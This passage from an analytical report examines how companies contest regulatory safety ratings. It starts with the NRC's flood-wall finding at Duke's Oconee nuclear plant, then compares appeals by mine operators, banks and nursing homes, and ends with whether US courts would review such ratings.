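A simplified calculation shows how much depended on this number. It multiplies the dam's failure rate by 7.25 percent, the share of floods that would peak level with the hole, and then by 73 percent, because the backup building would fail about 27 percent of the time even if it stayed dry, according to Duke's own analysis as Mitman reports it.

| Estimate of the dam's failure rate | Failures per 100,000 years | Delta-CDF, per million years | Colour |
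|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, 1995 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Green |
| NRC 2010, low end | 13 | 6.9 | White |
| NRC 2007, as Mitman gives it | 18 | 9.5 | White |
| NRC 2007, as Lochbaum gives it | 19.2 | 10.2 | Yellow |
| NRC 2010, average | 28 | 14.8 | Yellow |
| NRC 2010, high end | 48 | 25.4 | Yellow |

With Duke's rate, the calculation gives 0.7 in a million, the same as Duke's own total excluding earthquakes. With the NRC's rates, the finding's colour depends on which reasonable estimate is used, and even two reports of the same 2007 figure lead to different colours. The NRC's reassessment team distributed the flood depths differently, so it got 8.22 in a million.

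The share of floods that reach the hole matters just as much. For the finding to be Red at the 2007 or 2010 rate, half to three-quarters of dam failures would have to produce a flood that peaked within the 3.5-inch band. The 1983 study had put the water at the bottom of the band, so that may be less unlikely than it sounds.

The 1992 study has the opposite effect. If the water reached a depth of 12 feet or more, it would pour over the five-foot wall with or without the hole, so the missing cover would add almost nothing to the risk. Hamilton made this point about the 20 percent of floods in Duke's model that overtopped the wall. If Duke had argued this for all floods, it might have got the finding reduced to Green, but it would have had to admit that the wall was useless. Dam failure alone would then have threatened the core about 18 times in 100,000 years, more than twice the figure Duke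 gave for all causes.

### Why the rating stayed White

The team's slides showed a possible delta-CDF anywhere from White to Red. The staff gave weight to Oconee's lack of a second line of defence behind the backup building in such a flood, which meant that any weakness in the building's wall directly raised the chance of core damage. They called this a "blended qualitative and quantitative perspective", and did not try to narrow the range to a best estimate that would set the colour.

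On the last slide, headed "Judgment needed", the staff asked two questions. The first was whether a 3.5-inch reduction in the wall for more than a year raised core damage frequency by more than one in a million. The second was whether the NRC should inspect further to learn why a company had left a hole for two years in the only barrier between a flood and core damage. A yes to the second could justify a White even if nobody could answer the first. This fits the purpose of the ratings, but it means a company with a better flood calculation has little chance of winning.

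According to an NRC assessment of the plant, the White finding and a White performance indicator together put all three units in Column 3 from the last quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2007. The supplemental inspection took place in August 2007. The NRC did not answer Duke's second appeal until November, after the period in Column 3 had ended.

### What the appeal exposed

The NRC had several earlier chances to notice that Duke's figure was wrong. Circle (2009) recounts in an internal presentation, *Oconee Nuclear Station External Flood Protection Concern*, that inspectors questioned the height of the wall in 1994. Duke submitted its flood analysis in 1995, and the NRC closed its review in 2000 without objecting to the company's dam failure rate. During the renewal of Oconee's licences, Duke considered raising the wall to ten feet but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost,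 and Mitman notes that the NRC agreed. A failure rate more than ten times higher would have made the benefit much larger.

The staff also learned that nobody could produce the 1983 study. The only flood calculation still available, from 1992, showed that the wall was too low, according to the NRC staff briefing *Oconee Flood Protection*. The staff worried that other plants had copied the low dam failure rate, and by 2009 they had identified six more sites that might have a similar weakness.

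In August 2008 the NRC formally asked Duke to explain its flood protection. Duke answered that a dam failure was not credible. The agency disagreed and said the company must plan for one regardless of its probability. Duke raised the walls to 7.5 feet in February 2009, but later that year its own improved model predicted about 18.5 feet of water. Duke committed to 15 protective measures in June 2010, and in January 2011 the NRC set 19.5 feet as the flood height the site must withstand.

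Whether Duke has met that standard is still in dispute. NRC (2016) announced that the completed modifications would adequately protect the plant. In 2021, Mitman found no record that the site was protected to 19 feet.

Lochbaum concluded that if Duke had accepted the White finding, it could have simply bolted the cover back on. Accepting it would probably have cost Duke less, and a company with a doubtful figure in its risk model has reason to be cautious about inviting further review. But the appeal was useful to the people living nearby because it uncovered a much greater danger than the hole.

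### Which arguments moved an estimate

Some disputes are about whether a shortfall existed or how many there were, rather than about the risk calculation. Duke lost this kind of argument in 2007 and again in a later Oconee case about a degraded line in the backup building's reactor coolant makeup system. At the conference on the later case, Duke proposed that two findings were a single shortfall. The NRC kept them separate, citing in part causes that Duke had acknowledged there, including a badly chosen strainer and inadequate testing.

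Facts about the equipment had more effect. The NRC's specialists could check the earthquake study, an engineering analysis of one dam, and it cut the agency's original estimate by almost half. Duke had less success with the 4.71-foot flood because it could not produce the calculation. In another Oconee case, a preliminary rating did fall. In 2011 the NRC examined heater circuit breakers that Duke had installed without showing that they could work in the expected conditions. Two findings had preliminary ratings of greater than Green, but only one stayed above Green in the NRC's *Final Significance Determination of One Yellow Finding and One Green Finding*. The colours alone do not show which argument lowered the other rating.

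Dated records make it easier to establish how long a fault lasted. Nobody at Oconee disputed that the cover had been off for two years, and shortening that to 18 months would not have lowered the risk estimate, since delta-CDF is an average over one year. Under the NRC's first estimate, the finding would have been Green only if the cover had been off for less than about 111 days. Under the second, the limit would have been about 44 days.

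Duke's argument about operators did not address the hole in the wall. Hamilton wrote that staff would have plenty of time to reach the backup building after a dam failure, but staff inside it could do little if water came through the wall and disabled the equipment. A claim that they would have noticed the hole and sealed it in time would have been more relevant. The NRC would then have had to estimate how likely they were to succeed, which neither side did in the appeal.

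Disputes about how often rare events occur are the hardest to settle, and a company's own experience can easily mislead it. In 2010 the NRC found weaknesses in the flood protection at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #48* describes the owner's reply that the plant had run for over three decades without a flood that needed those protections. This was weak evidence, because a flood with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 74 percent chance of not occurring in 30 years, and one with a 0.1 percent chance each year would almost certainly not occur in that time. The NRC rated the finding Yellow anyway, one of only two Yellows among 827 findings that year. The Missouri River surrounded the plant in June 2011, eight months after the rating.

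Oconee had one of the oldest full risk models in the industry, published in 1984, and Duke had updated it more than once. The model could show what would fail if water got into the backup building, but the estimated chance of the flood itself depended on a handful of old dam failures and a judgement about which of them resembled Jocassee. Correcting Duke's error improved the estimate, but it still depended on that judgement. When the NRC later set the height of the plant's flood protection, it used a conservative flood scenario instead of the dam's estimated failure rate. In an August 2008 internal email, an NRC staff member had written that "adequate protection is a different animal", so the methods used for ratings did not apply.

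## Contested ratings in mines, banks and nursing homes

At Oconee, both sides had a risk model but disagreed about which past dam failures to count. Mine inspectors, bank examiners and nursing-home surveyors have no such model for most of what they grade, so they rely on written criteria and their own judgement. Companies contest these grades too, sometimes before a body that had no part in giving them. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC for roughly this kind of independent review in 2019.

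### Mines: one mark and a separate commission

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Labor Department, inspects American mines. For each violation, the inspector notes how likely an injury is, how severe it would be and how many miners it could affect, then decides whether the violation is "significant and substantial". A mine with too many significant and substantial violations can be placed in "pattern of violations" status, after which further such violations bring orders to withdraw miners from the affected area.

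The usual legal test comes from *Mathies Coal*, a 1984 decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes between operators and the Labor Department. The government must show four things:

- the operator broke a mandatory safety standard
- the violation contributed to a distinct safety hazard
- the hazard was reasonably likely to lead to an injury
- the injury was reasonably likely to be serious

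The commission has since reworded the second step, which is now to determine how likely the violation was to cause the danger the standard guards against.

Suppose an inspector finds a conveyor belt without its guard. The operator admits that the guard was missing but says the belt ran behind a locked gate, so nobody was likely to get caught in it. The operator is disputing the third step. Because "reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold, the operator needs better evidence of how people move around the belt, not a rival calculation.

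An operator can contest the violation, the mark, the penalty or all three. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *House Hearing Tuesday to Examine FMSHRC Backlog* (2010), the commission is an independent agency where cases go first to administrative law judges and can then be reviewed by a panel of commissioners. The Labor Department must prove its case, including the mark. A judge can remove a mark but can't add one that the inspector omitted, so a grade that is too low goes uncorrected, much as it does at the NRC.

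This is the strongest review in any of the three systems, and around 2010 it was also the slowest.

### The backlog at the mine commission

Fatal accidents in 2005 and 2006 led to tougher enforcement and heavier penalties, and mine operators began to contest far more citations. At a 2010 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator said operators had contested roughly 7 percent of citations in 2006 and more than 25 percent in 2009. Occupational Health & Safety quotes a House committee's figure of 67 percent of all penalties. Both could be right if the House figure is a share of the total dollar amount, since operators have the most reason to contest the citations with the largest penalties.

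The commission's pending cases rose from 2,100 in 2006 to about 16,000 in early 2010. The mine safety agency testified to the House Committee on Education and Labor (2010) that some 82,000 violations and $210 million in penalties were pending there, or about $2,600 a violation. Most operators filed no contests, but a few contested everything they received. The commission had ten judges with an average of 746 cases each, according to *MSHA*, a Safety+Health news report. Those were fewer than half of the pending cases. The others included cases without a hearing date and settlements awaiting the commission's approval.

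Everyone agreed that contests had multiplied, but they disagreed about why. The Labor Department blamed the incentive to stall. Operators still had to repair the hazard, but a contest postponed the penalty and, under the rules of the time, kept the violation from counting towards a pattern. As the backlog grew, operators with no defence had more reason to contest. ISHN's *DOL says additional attorneys are reducing MSHA backlog* reports a department official's warning that mine operators would keep contesting "as a way of gaining time" unless the backlog shrank. Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers, made the same complaint at the House hearing and said that cases took more than a year.

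The industry blamed the agency. Bruce Watzman of the National Mining Association, in remarks reported by International Mining, said that operators and inspectors used to settle disputes informally and that the small fixed fees for minor violations had rarely been worth fighting. He also called the criteria highly subjective and said that some inspectors lacked training. His most useful point was that inspectors never learned why a citation had failed, so they kept writing the same one. None of this contradicts the department's account. Ending informal settlement and raising penalties at about the same time would both have sent more disputes to the judges, and the two effects can't be separated using the contest figures.

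Congress provided $23 million in July 2010 to help clear the backlog. A joint plan by the Labor Department and the commission, published by FMSHRC, targeted about 63,000 citations in 10,500 cases. A later joint report on the FMSHRC website mentions 89 temporary staff, 74 of them lawyers, and extra judges. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the agencies had resolved two-thirds of the targeted cases after a year. It also reported that 17,100 cases were still pending, only about 500 fewer than the year before, because more than 11,000 new ones had come in.

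Based on those numbers, the agencies disposed of about 11,500 cases in the year. At that rate they would have needed another 18 months to clear the remaining cases, even if operators had filed no new ones. The emergency money comes to about $2,200 for each targeted case. A typical case had six citations, which at the average penalty would total about $15,000.

In 2013 the Labor Department reduced the incentive to contest violations by changing its rule on patterns of violations. It can now count a contested violation before it becomes final. That brought mine regulation closer to the NRC's practice of counting a rating while the licensee appeals.

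The backlog figures cover cases, citations and dollars, but not how many "significant and substantial" marks operators got removed. A progress report from FMSHRC, for example, counts 1,850 cases and 11,190 citations disposed of but omits what happened to the marks. The commission's judges did treat the mark as important. According to the same report, they gave backlog cases with many such citations priority second only to those alleging an "unwarrantable failure", a more serious kind of negligence. A count of removed marks would reflect bargaining as well as error, because many cases ended in settlement, where the department can drop a mark in exchange for a quick payment even if it thinks the inspector was right.

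### Banks: an appeal inside each agency

Four federal agencies examine American banks and credit unions, usually once a year. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Hill, 2015), the main study of how institutions contest the results, describes the rating system, called CAMELS after the initials of the areas graded. Examiners grade capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and add an overall grade on the same scale. (Credit unions had no market-risk grade at the time.) The overall grade is not an average, because examiners may consider anything that bears significantly on the bank's condition.

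A rating of 3 or worse means supervisors have at least some concern. It can lead to a formal order, higher deposit insurance premiums, limits on growth and restrictions on hiring senior executives. Hill cites a trade estimate that an enforcement action costs a bank with only $100 million in assets between $750,000 and $1 million.

Banks also have to contest their grades in private. The examination report belongs to the regulator, and a bank that discloses it risks administrative and criminal penalties. In 1999 the appeals committee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) upheld a finding that a bank had broken this rule by copying members of Congress on its appeal.

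The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, created an ombudsman in 1993 to hear appeals. Samuel Golden, the first ombudsman, recalled to Hill that bankers had told the incoming Clinton administration they wanted somewhere to go other than "the fox in the henhouse". In 1994 Congress required all four agencies to provide an independent appeal. The reviewer works for the same agency but, under the statute's definition of independence, which the FDIC quotes in its final 2026 guidelines, does not report, directly or indirectly, to whoever made the decision.

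The agencies reviewed appeals differently. Golden reconsidered each case from scratch, visited the bank about 95 percent of the time and could make a grade worse. His successor, Larry Hattix, rarely visited and reviewed whether examiners had applied the agency's standards properly. At the FDIC, the bank had the burden of proof and had to appeal first to the director of the division that examined it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, banks are supposed to have the same rights in every district, but Hill found that the New York branch reviewed cases afresh, while Kansas City usually did not and Minneapolis did not allow it. The credit union regulator kept its appeal files in a cardboard box, which one committee chair handed to the next in 2011.

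### What happened to bank appeals

Hill collected the outcomes up to 2012, partly through freedom of information requests. In the table, "changed" covers full and partial wins, and the last column leaves out appeals that the bank withdrew or that otherwise ended without a ruling for either side.

| Agency | Period | Appeals | Upheld | Changed | Changed, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
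| OCC ombudsman | 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 | 63 | 41% |
| Federal Reserve | 2001–2012 | 25 | 17 | 5 | 23% |
| FDIC | 2005–2012 | 58 | 35 | 5 | 13% |
| Credit union regulator | 2002–2012 | 142 | 99 | 26 | 21% |

Institutions won outright in 31 of 157 appeals at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which fits Hill's conclusion that they seldom win. But if partial wins count, the ombudsman changed two decisions in five.

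Hill's stronger finding is that few institutions appealed. In 2012 the OCC supervised 1,783 banks and its ombudsman decided nine appeals, about one for every 200 banks. The FDIC supervised 4,466 banks and received six appeals. The OCC had 21 appeals in 1994, but there were roughly twice as many banks then, so the rate per bank was similar in both years.

The banks that appealed mostly did so over grades that relied most on examiners' judgement and where moving one grade mattered most. Of the 47 OCC appeals over CAMELS grades, 37 challenged the overall grade and 32 the management grade, while only 11 challenged the grade for sensitivity to market risk. Of the 140 grades disclosed in the OCC's summaries, 79 were 3s. Moving from 3 to 2 takes a bank out of the zone of supervisory concern, so a bank graded 3 has the same reason to appeal as a reactor owner whose finding is just over a colour threshold.

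The time an appeal took was not much of an obstacle. The OCC aimed to decide in 45 days, and Hattix thought the average was closer to 60. An FDIC appeal could take longer, with 45 days for the director and up to 135 for the committee. Because the grade normally stayed in force during an appeal, a bank gained nothing by delaying the decision.

Banks have a reason not to appeal that a mine operator with one bad conveyor belt may not have, because the same agency's examiners will return the next year to make similar judgements. Congress required safeguards against retaliation, and the OCC ombudsman must contact a bank twice after its appeal to ask whether any has occurred. Hattix had sent a few complaints to the Inspector General. The appeals record cannot show how many banks never appealed because they feared retaliation.

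### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' trade publication, compared an FDIC appeal to a football match in which the referee who made the call also reviews the replay. It objected that many members of the agency's appeals committee were senior officials involved in supervision. In July 2025 the FDIC proposed replacing the committee with a separate Office of Supervisory Appeals. The agency had set up a similar office in 2021 but returned to the committee the next year, which explains the "Again" in the title of a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026).

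In *Guidelines to Establish the Office of Supervisory Appeals*, the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill (2026), describes reviewers hired from outside whose only job is to decide appeals. The office is now the last level of appeal. It opened on 4 August 2026 with three reviewing officials, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026).

The FDIC's new rule also lets banks appeal in certain cases where an enforcement action is proposed or pending, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC adds banker to regulatory appeals board in final rule*. The FDIC previously had the strictest policy of the four agencies on findings connected with such an action. The same rule requires panels to include someone with industry experience, which puts the reviewers further from the examiners and closer to the banks. Outsiders cannot see the grades, so they cannot argue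 that a panel has been too lenient.

The OCC proposed its own changes in February 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* describes an Appeals Board under a deputy comptroller, with the ombudsman as an impartial go-between. The ombudsman's office, which changed more grades than any other reviewer in Hill's data, would apparently no longer make the decision.

Hill's figures end before the new arrangements began, and neither agency has had time to build up a record under them. There is also little to compare the results with. Tahyar (2025) told a House hearing that there were no overall studies of whether bank supervision works and no good data on how it operates in practice.

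### Nursing homes: a grid and an informal review

State agencies inspect American nursing homes at least every 15 months under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs those two public health insurance programmes. Complaints from residents and families can trigger extra inspections. Inspectors cite a "deficiency" for each federal standard the home fails to meet, and they grade it by how much harm it did or could do and by how many residents it affected. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* explains these two measures, which CMS calls severity and scope and which together determine the deficiency's letter grade.

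| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for minimal harm | A | B | C |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Actual harm | G | H | I |
| Immediate jeopardy | J | K | L |

Since 1995, a nursing home has been able to ask for informal dispute resolution instead of, or as well as, a formal appeal. The home writes to the state agency within ten days of receiving the list of deficiencies and explains what it disputes. The agency considers the documents and may hold a phone call or meeting. According to *Informal Dispute Resolution for Nursing Facilities* (2005), a federal audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 48 states' policies allowed someone who had not taken part in the inspection to be involved. But 40 states also routinely included the original inspectors or their representatives, usually to answer questions.

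The home can dispute whether the deficiency exists, but it can dispute the letter grade only if the grade amounts to immediate jeopardy or "substandard quality of care", a category for the more serious failures in areas such as treatment and residents' rights. Guidance from the Washington State Department of Social and Health Services repeats this rule. In the audit, however, 9 percent of requests challenged the letter grade when the rule did not allow it, and no state refused to consider those requests.

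### When a judge can review the letter

A formal appeal goes to an administrative law judge at the Departmental Appeals Board, which is part of the federal health department but separate from CMS. The home has 60 days from the notice of a penalty or other sanction to file. If CMS imposes no sanction, the home normally has nothing to appeal.

Even then, federal regulations let the judge review the level of a deficiency only if a lower level would change the range of fines that CMS could collect, or if the home has lost its approval to train nurse aides because of a finding of substandard care. When the judge does review the level, the judge must uphold CMS's decision unless it is clearly erroneous.

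For a nursing home fined by the day, immediate jeopardy separates the higher range of fines from the lower one. Suppose inspectors grade a fall J, which is immediate jeopardy, and the home argues for G, an isolated case of actual harm. The judge can review the grade because a successful appeal would move the fine to the lower range. If inspectors grade the fall G and the home argues for D, the judge normally cannot review the grade because both are in the lower range, even though G means a resident was hurt and D means nobody was.

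The NRC restricts which arguments a licensee can use on appeal. A nursing home can present any relevant evidence about the level of harm, but only if a different level would change the consequences.

### How often nursing-home findings change

The Inspector General's auditors looked at 347 disputes from 14 states in 2002, covering 1,211 of the more serious deficiencies (rated E or above). The states deleted 19 percent of the deficiencies, reworded another 19 percent, lowered the letter rating on 6 percent and raised it on fewer than 1 percent. About 45 percent changed, but only 25 percent were deleted or given a lower rating.

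Mukamel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *What Factors Contribute to Successful Appeals of Nursing Homes' Deficiencies*, studied 18,766 deficiencies disputed nationwide between 2005 and 2008. They found that 26 percent of disputes succeeded, counting only deletions and lower grades as successes. That is close to the auditors' 25 percent, even though the years and samples differed.

Mukamel and colleagues also estimate that homes got 2.6 percent of all deficiencies overturned, by multiplying the 26 percent by the roughly 10 percent of inspections that led to a dispute. This is probably too high, because a home cited for seven deficiencies may dispute only two, so the share of deficiencies disputed must be lower than the share of inspections disputed.

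The odds of success were lower for more severe deficiencies and for those involving abuse or neglect, but they depended most on what had prompted the inspection. The odds were 1.74 times as high after a routine inspection, and 0.66 times as high after a complaint inspection, as after an inspection that combined the two. If a deficiency from a combined inspection had a 26 percent chance of being overturned, a similar one would have about a 38 percent chance after a routine inspection and 19 percent after a complaint inspection.

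Mukamel and colleagues offer two explanations. Findings from complaints may be more accurate because inspectors are looking for something specific, or agencies may find it harder to drop a finding when a resident's family is waiting for the answer. The data don't show which is right, but the second would support the NRC's critics, who think that ratings tend to fall when only the company takes part. The researchers found no sign that the type of owner mattered, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

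In the 2002 sample, the states finished 80 percent of disputes within 60 days, though one took 312 days. Fines and other enforcement go ahead during a dispute. At the time of the sample, CMS was not supposed to publish a disputed deficiency until the dispute ended, so homes benefited from the delay. The McKnight's guest column *New nursing home inspection reporting creates questions for facilities* describes a newer arrangement, in which a disputed citation appears on the public website during the dispute and stays there if the home loses.

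Residents have no equivalent right. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, objects to this and cites a New York Times investigation that found the appeals almost entirely secret. It also argues that states understate many deficiencies even before any appeal.

CMS later added a second, independent review for cases in which it plans to collect a fine before the appeal is over. According to CMS data cited in the McKnight's column, homes are twice as likely to get a favourable result there as in the ordinary process. But homes facing fines may prepare better cases, and the independent reviewer's result does not bind CMS. CMS is especially likely to reject that result in cases of immediate jeopardy, according to the column.

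### Independence, stakes or cost

The table sets out the best available figure for each system.

| System | How often companies contest | How often the decision changes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Over 25% of citations (2009) | Unknown for the mark | More than a year (around 2010) |
| Banks under the OCC | 9 appeals from 1,783 banks (2012) | 41% of decided appeals (1994–2012) | About 60 days (2013) |
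| Nursing homes | About 10% of inspections (2005–2008) | 26% of disputed deficiencies (2005–2008) | Within 60 days in 80% of cases (2002) |

The burden of contesting, minus any benefit the company gets from delay, best explains the second column. A nursing home only has to write a letter. A mine operator around 2010 could file a contest and put off both the fine and the risk of pattern status for a year or more. A bank needs its board's approval and a written case, the grade stays in force during the appeal, and the examiners will return. Reactor owners are in much the same position as banks, and they also seldom appeal.

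The stakes only partly explain how often companies contest ratings. Companies do respond to consequences, since mine operators started contesting when penalties rose and banks appeal mostly over ratings of 3. But mines contested far more often than banks, even though the average contested mine violation carried a fine of about $2,600 and a bad rating can cost a small bank hundreds of thousands of dollars.

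The reviewer's independence may not explain how often appeals change decisions. The OCC's ombudsman, who reported directly to the head of the agency, changed 41 percent, while the FDIC's process, which began with the director of the division that had done the examining, changed 13 percent. That gap is too large to be chance. But an OCC bank could instead appeal to the deputy comptroller who supervised its examiners, and in the incomplete list that Hill obtained, those officials changed four of the ten cases they decided, almost the same rate as the ombudsman.

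Higher-level reviewers at the Federal Reserve and the credit union regulator did not change decisions more often than first-level reviewers either. The Federal Reserve's initial review panels changed four decisions, and the district bank presidents above them changed none of six. The credit union regulator's regional offices, which oversee the examiners, amended 25 of 140 decisions. Its independent committee overturned one of six, a refusal to reimburse a $5,000 grant. First-level reviewers probably correct the obvious mistakes, which leaves harder cases for the reviewers above them.

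The evidence from nursing homes is consistent with this. State agencies reviewing their own inspections, often with the inspectors present, still deleted or downgraded about a quarter of the disputed deficiencies. These agencies could re-examine the facts. The NRC's appeal panels mostly cannot, and no appeal there is known to have changed a rating. What reviewers are allowed to reconsider may therefore matter more than whom they work for, although this compares very different industries.

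These success rates are all hard to interpret because companies choose which ratings to contest. If contesting is expensive, companies should bring only their strongest cases and win more of them. That fits the OCC but not the FDIC, whose banks appealed even less often and usually lost. A high success rate also doesn't show that the reviewer was right. Mukamel and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for deciding which appeals deserved to succeed, and there is none for bank grades or the mark on a mine violation either.

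CMS could run a cleaner test than any of these comparisons by sending a random sample of disputes to both its ordinary and its independent reviewers, without telling either group what the other had decided. For mines, a simpler count would help. The commission is the only fully separate body of the three, and it could publish how often judges removed the mark after a hearing, not counting marks dropped in settlements. That would at least show how often outside review changes a safety grade.

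## Whether a US court would review a rating, and how closely

A company that fails to persuade an agency's own reviewers can try a federal court. No court appears to have ruled on an NRC colour rating, so the likely answer has to be inferred from cases about wetlands, banks, medical devices and telephone companies. Those cases suggest a court would probably not review a colour that brings only extra inspection. If one did, it would examine the NRC's reasons and defer to most of its engineering judgments.

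### What counts as a final decision

Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Unless another statute provides for review, they can challenge only "final agency action", and only if they have no other adequate remedy in a court.

The Supreme Court set the modern test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon had challenged an opinion by federal wildlife officials that a water project threatened endangered fish. Although the opinion was formally advice to the agency running the project, the Court held that it was final because it completed the officials' decision-making and had legal consequences. The agency was safe from penalties for harming the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions.

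The U.S. Supreme Court applied both conditions in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). Three companies wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Army Corps of Engineers formally determined that the Clean Water Act covered the site's wetlands. The determination did not order the companies to do anything, but it had a legal consequence because it denied them the five years of protection from government enforcement that the opposite finding would have given.

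The Corps argued that the companies could instead dig without a permit and defend themselves if the government sued, or apply for a permit and challenge the result in court. The justices thought neither option was adequate, because digging without a permit risked serious penalties and applications were slow and expensive (one study put the average at 788 days and $271,596). It also did not matter that the Corps could revise its finding if new information arrived, since agencies can do that with most decisions.

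Before 1997 the Court sometimes asked whether a decision had an "immediate and practical impact" on a business, a test that many bad ratings would pass. The Congressional Research Service explains that *Bennett* effectively replaced this test, although the justices still use some of its language. Crowell & Moring's *In Victory for Regulated Community, U.S. Supreme Court Allows Review* notes that Justice Ginsburg relied on the older wording in *Hawkes*. Justice Kagan, writing separately, relied instead on the agencies' binding agreement to honour the Corps' findings.

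### A Red finding that brings only more inspection

A preliminary colour would fail the first condition, because the NRC is still asking for evidence. A final letter probably meets it. The licensee might not have to use the NRC's own appeal first. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company suing under the Administrative Procedure Act can skip an agency appeal unless a statute requires it, or a rule requires it and suspends the decision during the appeal. An NRC rating stays in force during an appeal, so the exception for agency rules probably would not apply.

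The harder condition to meet is that the rating has legal consequences. A Red finding puts a plant in Column 4, which brings deeper inspection and written commitments. The NRC would say that none of this changes the licence. It can inspect a plant closely whatever a finding's colour, and it does not fine a company for disagreeing with the colour. If the company broke its commitments, the NRC could issue an order, which the company could then challenge.

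The licensee's best argument for review is probably that it must pay for the extra inspection, which follows almost automatically from the colour of the finding. A Green finding would have avoided that cost, much as the opposite finding would have protected the peat companies in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes*.

The comparison is weaker than it first looks, because the Corps had bound itself for five years, while a Green finding gives a licensee no enforceable right to be left alone. The Action Matrix is in a staff manual, and senior managers can depart from it. The NRC therefore has the better argument on a White finding. A Red finding is a closer case, because the consequences are larger and the staff have less choice about imposing them, but the agency would probably win that too.

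### Which court would hear it

A suit against most agencies starts in a federal district court, where the usual time limit for suing the government is six years. Under the Hobbs Act, challenges to the NRC's final orders in licensing proceedings go straight to a court of appeals, and the challenger has 60 days to file. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) stressed this deadline in its brief in a dispute over spent fuel at the closed San Onofre plant in California.

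Courts read the Hobbs Act broadly, so it may cover a rating even though a rating is not obviously a licensing order. In *Public Watchdogs v. Southern California Edison Company*, the San Onofre case, Judge Smith (2020) held that the Act covers decisions "preliminary, ancillary, or incidental" to licensing, including enforcement choices about a licensed plant. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. USNRC*, Judge Callahan (2024) took a case-by-case approach. The NRC had excused the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant from a licence renewal deadline, and Callahan thought this close enough to licensing for the Act to apply. Callahan added that NRC actions outside the Act can still go to a district court, where another appeals court had sent a challenge to an NRC fire-protection exemption in 2009.

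A rating comes out of an inspection, so it is less closely connected to licensing than a renewal deadline is. But the NRC could use Smith's reasoning to call the rating an enforcement decision tied to a licence. A licensee that sued in a district court might then learn, long after the 60-day deadline had passed, that it had chosen the wrong court. Filing in a court of appeals within 60 days would be safer.

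The NRC's internal appeal can take up to 105 days from the final letter, so it may run past that deadline. Asking an agency to reconsider an order normally postpones the deadline for the party that asked. It is unclear whether an appeal under the inspection manual would have the same effect.

### The bank that got part of the way

The closest case to a lawsuit over a colour rating is Builders Bank's suit against the FDIC. After an examination in June 2015, the FDIC gave the bank an overall CAMELS grade of 4, and the bank thought it deserved a 3. A district judge dismissed the case, ruling that the law left bank ratings to the agency's discretion.

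In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), Judge Easterbrook revived the bank's challenge to its rating. The FDIC relied on a statute that lets it decide how much capital a bank needs. Easterbrook assumed that no court could review that figure, but capital is only one of six graded areas, and a court might be able to review the others. Even on capital, the statute "does not insulate the agency's math". Suppose the FDIC required $5 million and the bank had $6 million, but examiners recorded a $1 million asset as a $1 million debt and counted only $4 million. A judge could correct that error without deciding how much capital the bank needs.

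Duke's mismatched dam count at Oconee was a similar error. If the NRC had made that mistake and based a colour rating on it, a judge could have recognised it without being an expert on dams.

Easterbrook also wrote that a bank rating "does not appear to be a final decision", and that the bank had not used the FDIC's own appeals committee. The court did not dismiss the case on either ground because the agency had raised neither. The rating's effect on the bank's insurance premiums made the dispute real enough for a court to hear, but Easterbrook did not say that this effect made the rating final. An agency that argued a rating was not final would have a good chance of winning. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Holds Open Narrow Path for Challenging Bank Supervisory Ratings* (2017) called the decision rare.

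No court ever reviewed Builders Bank's rating of 4. According to Justia's summary of *Builders Bank, LLC v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2019), the courts dismissed the suit as moot because the bank had merged into another business and was no longer a bank. They also refused to award it the premiums it said it had overpaid, since a claim for money belonged under other statutes and possibly in a different court.

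A reactor owner could easily have the same problem. The bank waited 19 months after its examination for a ruling that only let its case continue, while Oconee's whole stay in Column 3 lasted four quarters. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it was too short to litigate, but the licensee would have to show a reasonable prospect of facing the same dispute with the same regulator again. A licensee that wanted its inspection fees back might also have to bring a separate claim.

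### Warning letters and damage to reputation

Agencies often tell companies that they have broken the law without ordering them to do anything. In *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. FDA* (2012), makers of ear candles challenged letters from the Food and Drug Administration warning that their products were unapproved medical devices. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to review the letters because the FDA was still willing to hear the companies' side and the letters imposed no obligation.

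The same year, in *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, the US Supreme Court allowed an Idaho couple to challenge an Environmental Protection Agency order to restore a lot they had filled in. Every day of non-compliance exposed them to heavier penalties, and the justices found that the order had "all of the hallmarks" of finality. A final NRC colour, like this order, is the agency's settled view, but its legal effect seems closer to that of the ear-candle letters.

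Harm to reputation alone is probably not enough to get a rating reviewed. It can give a company standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring a lawsuit. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let a politician sue over the label "political propaganda" on films he wanted to show, because showing them could damage his reputation. But the agency's action must also be final. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), respirator makers challenged a government guide that recommended only some of the respirators the government had certified. The appeals court in Washington found nothing to review because the guide did not change anyone's legal rights, whatever its effect on sales.

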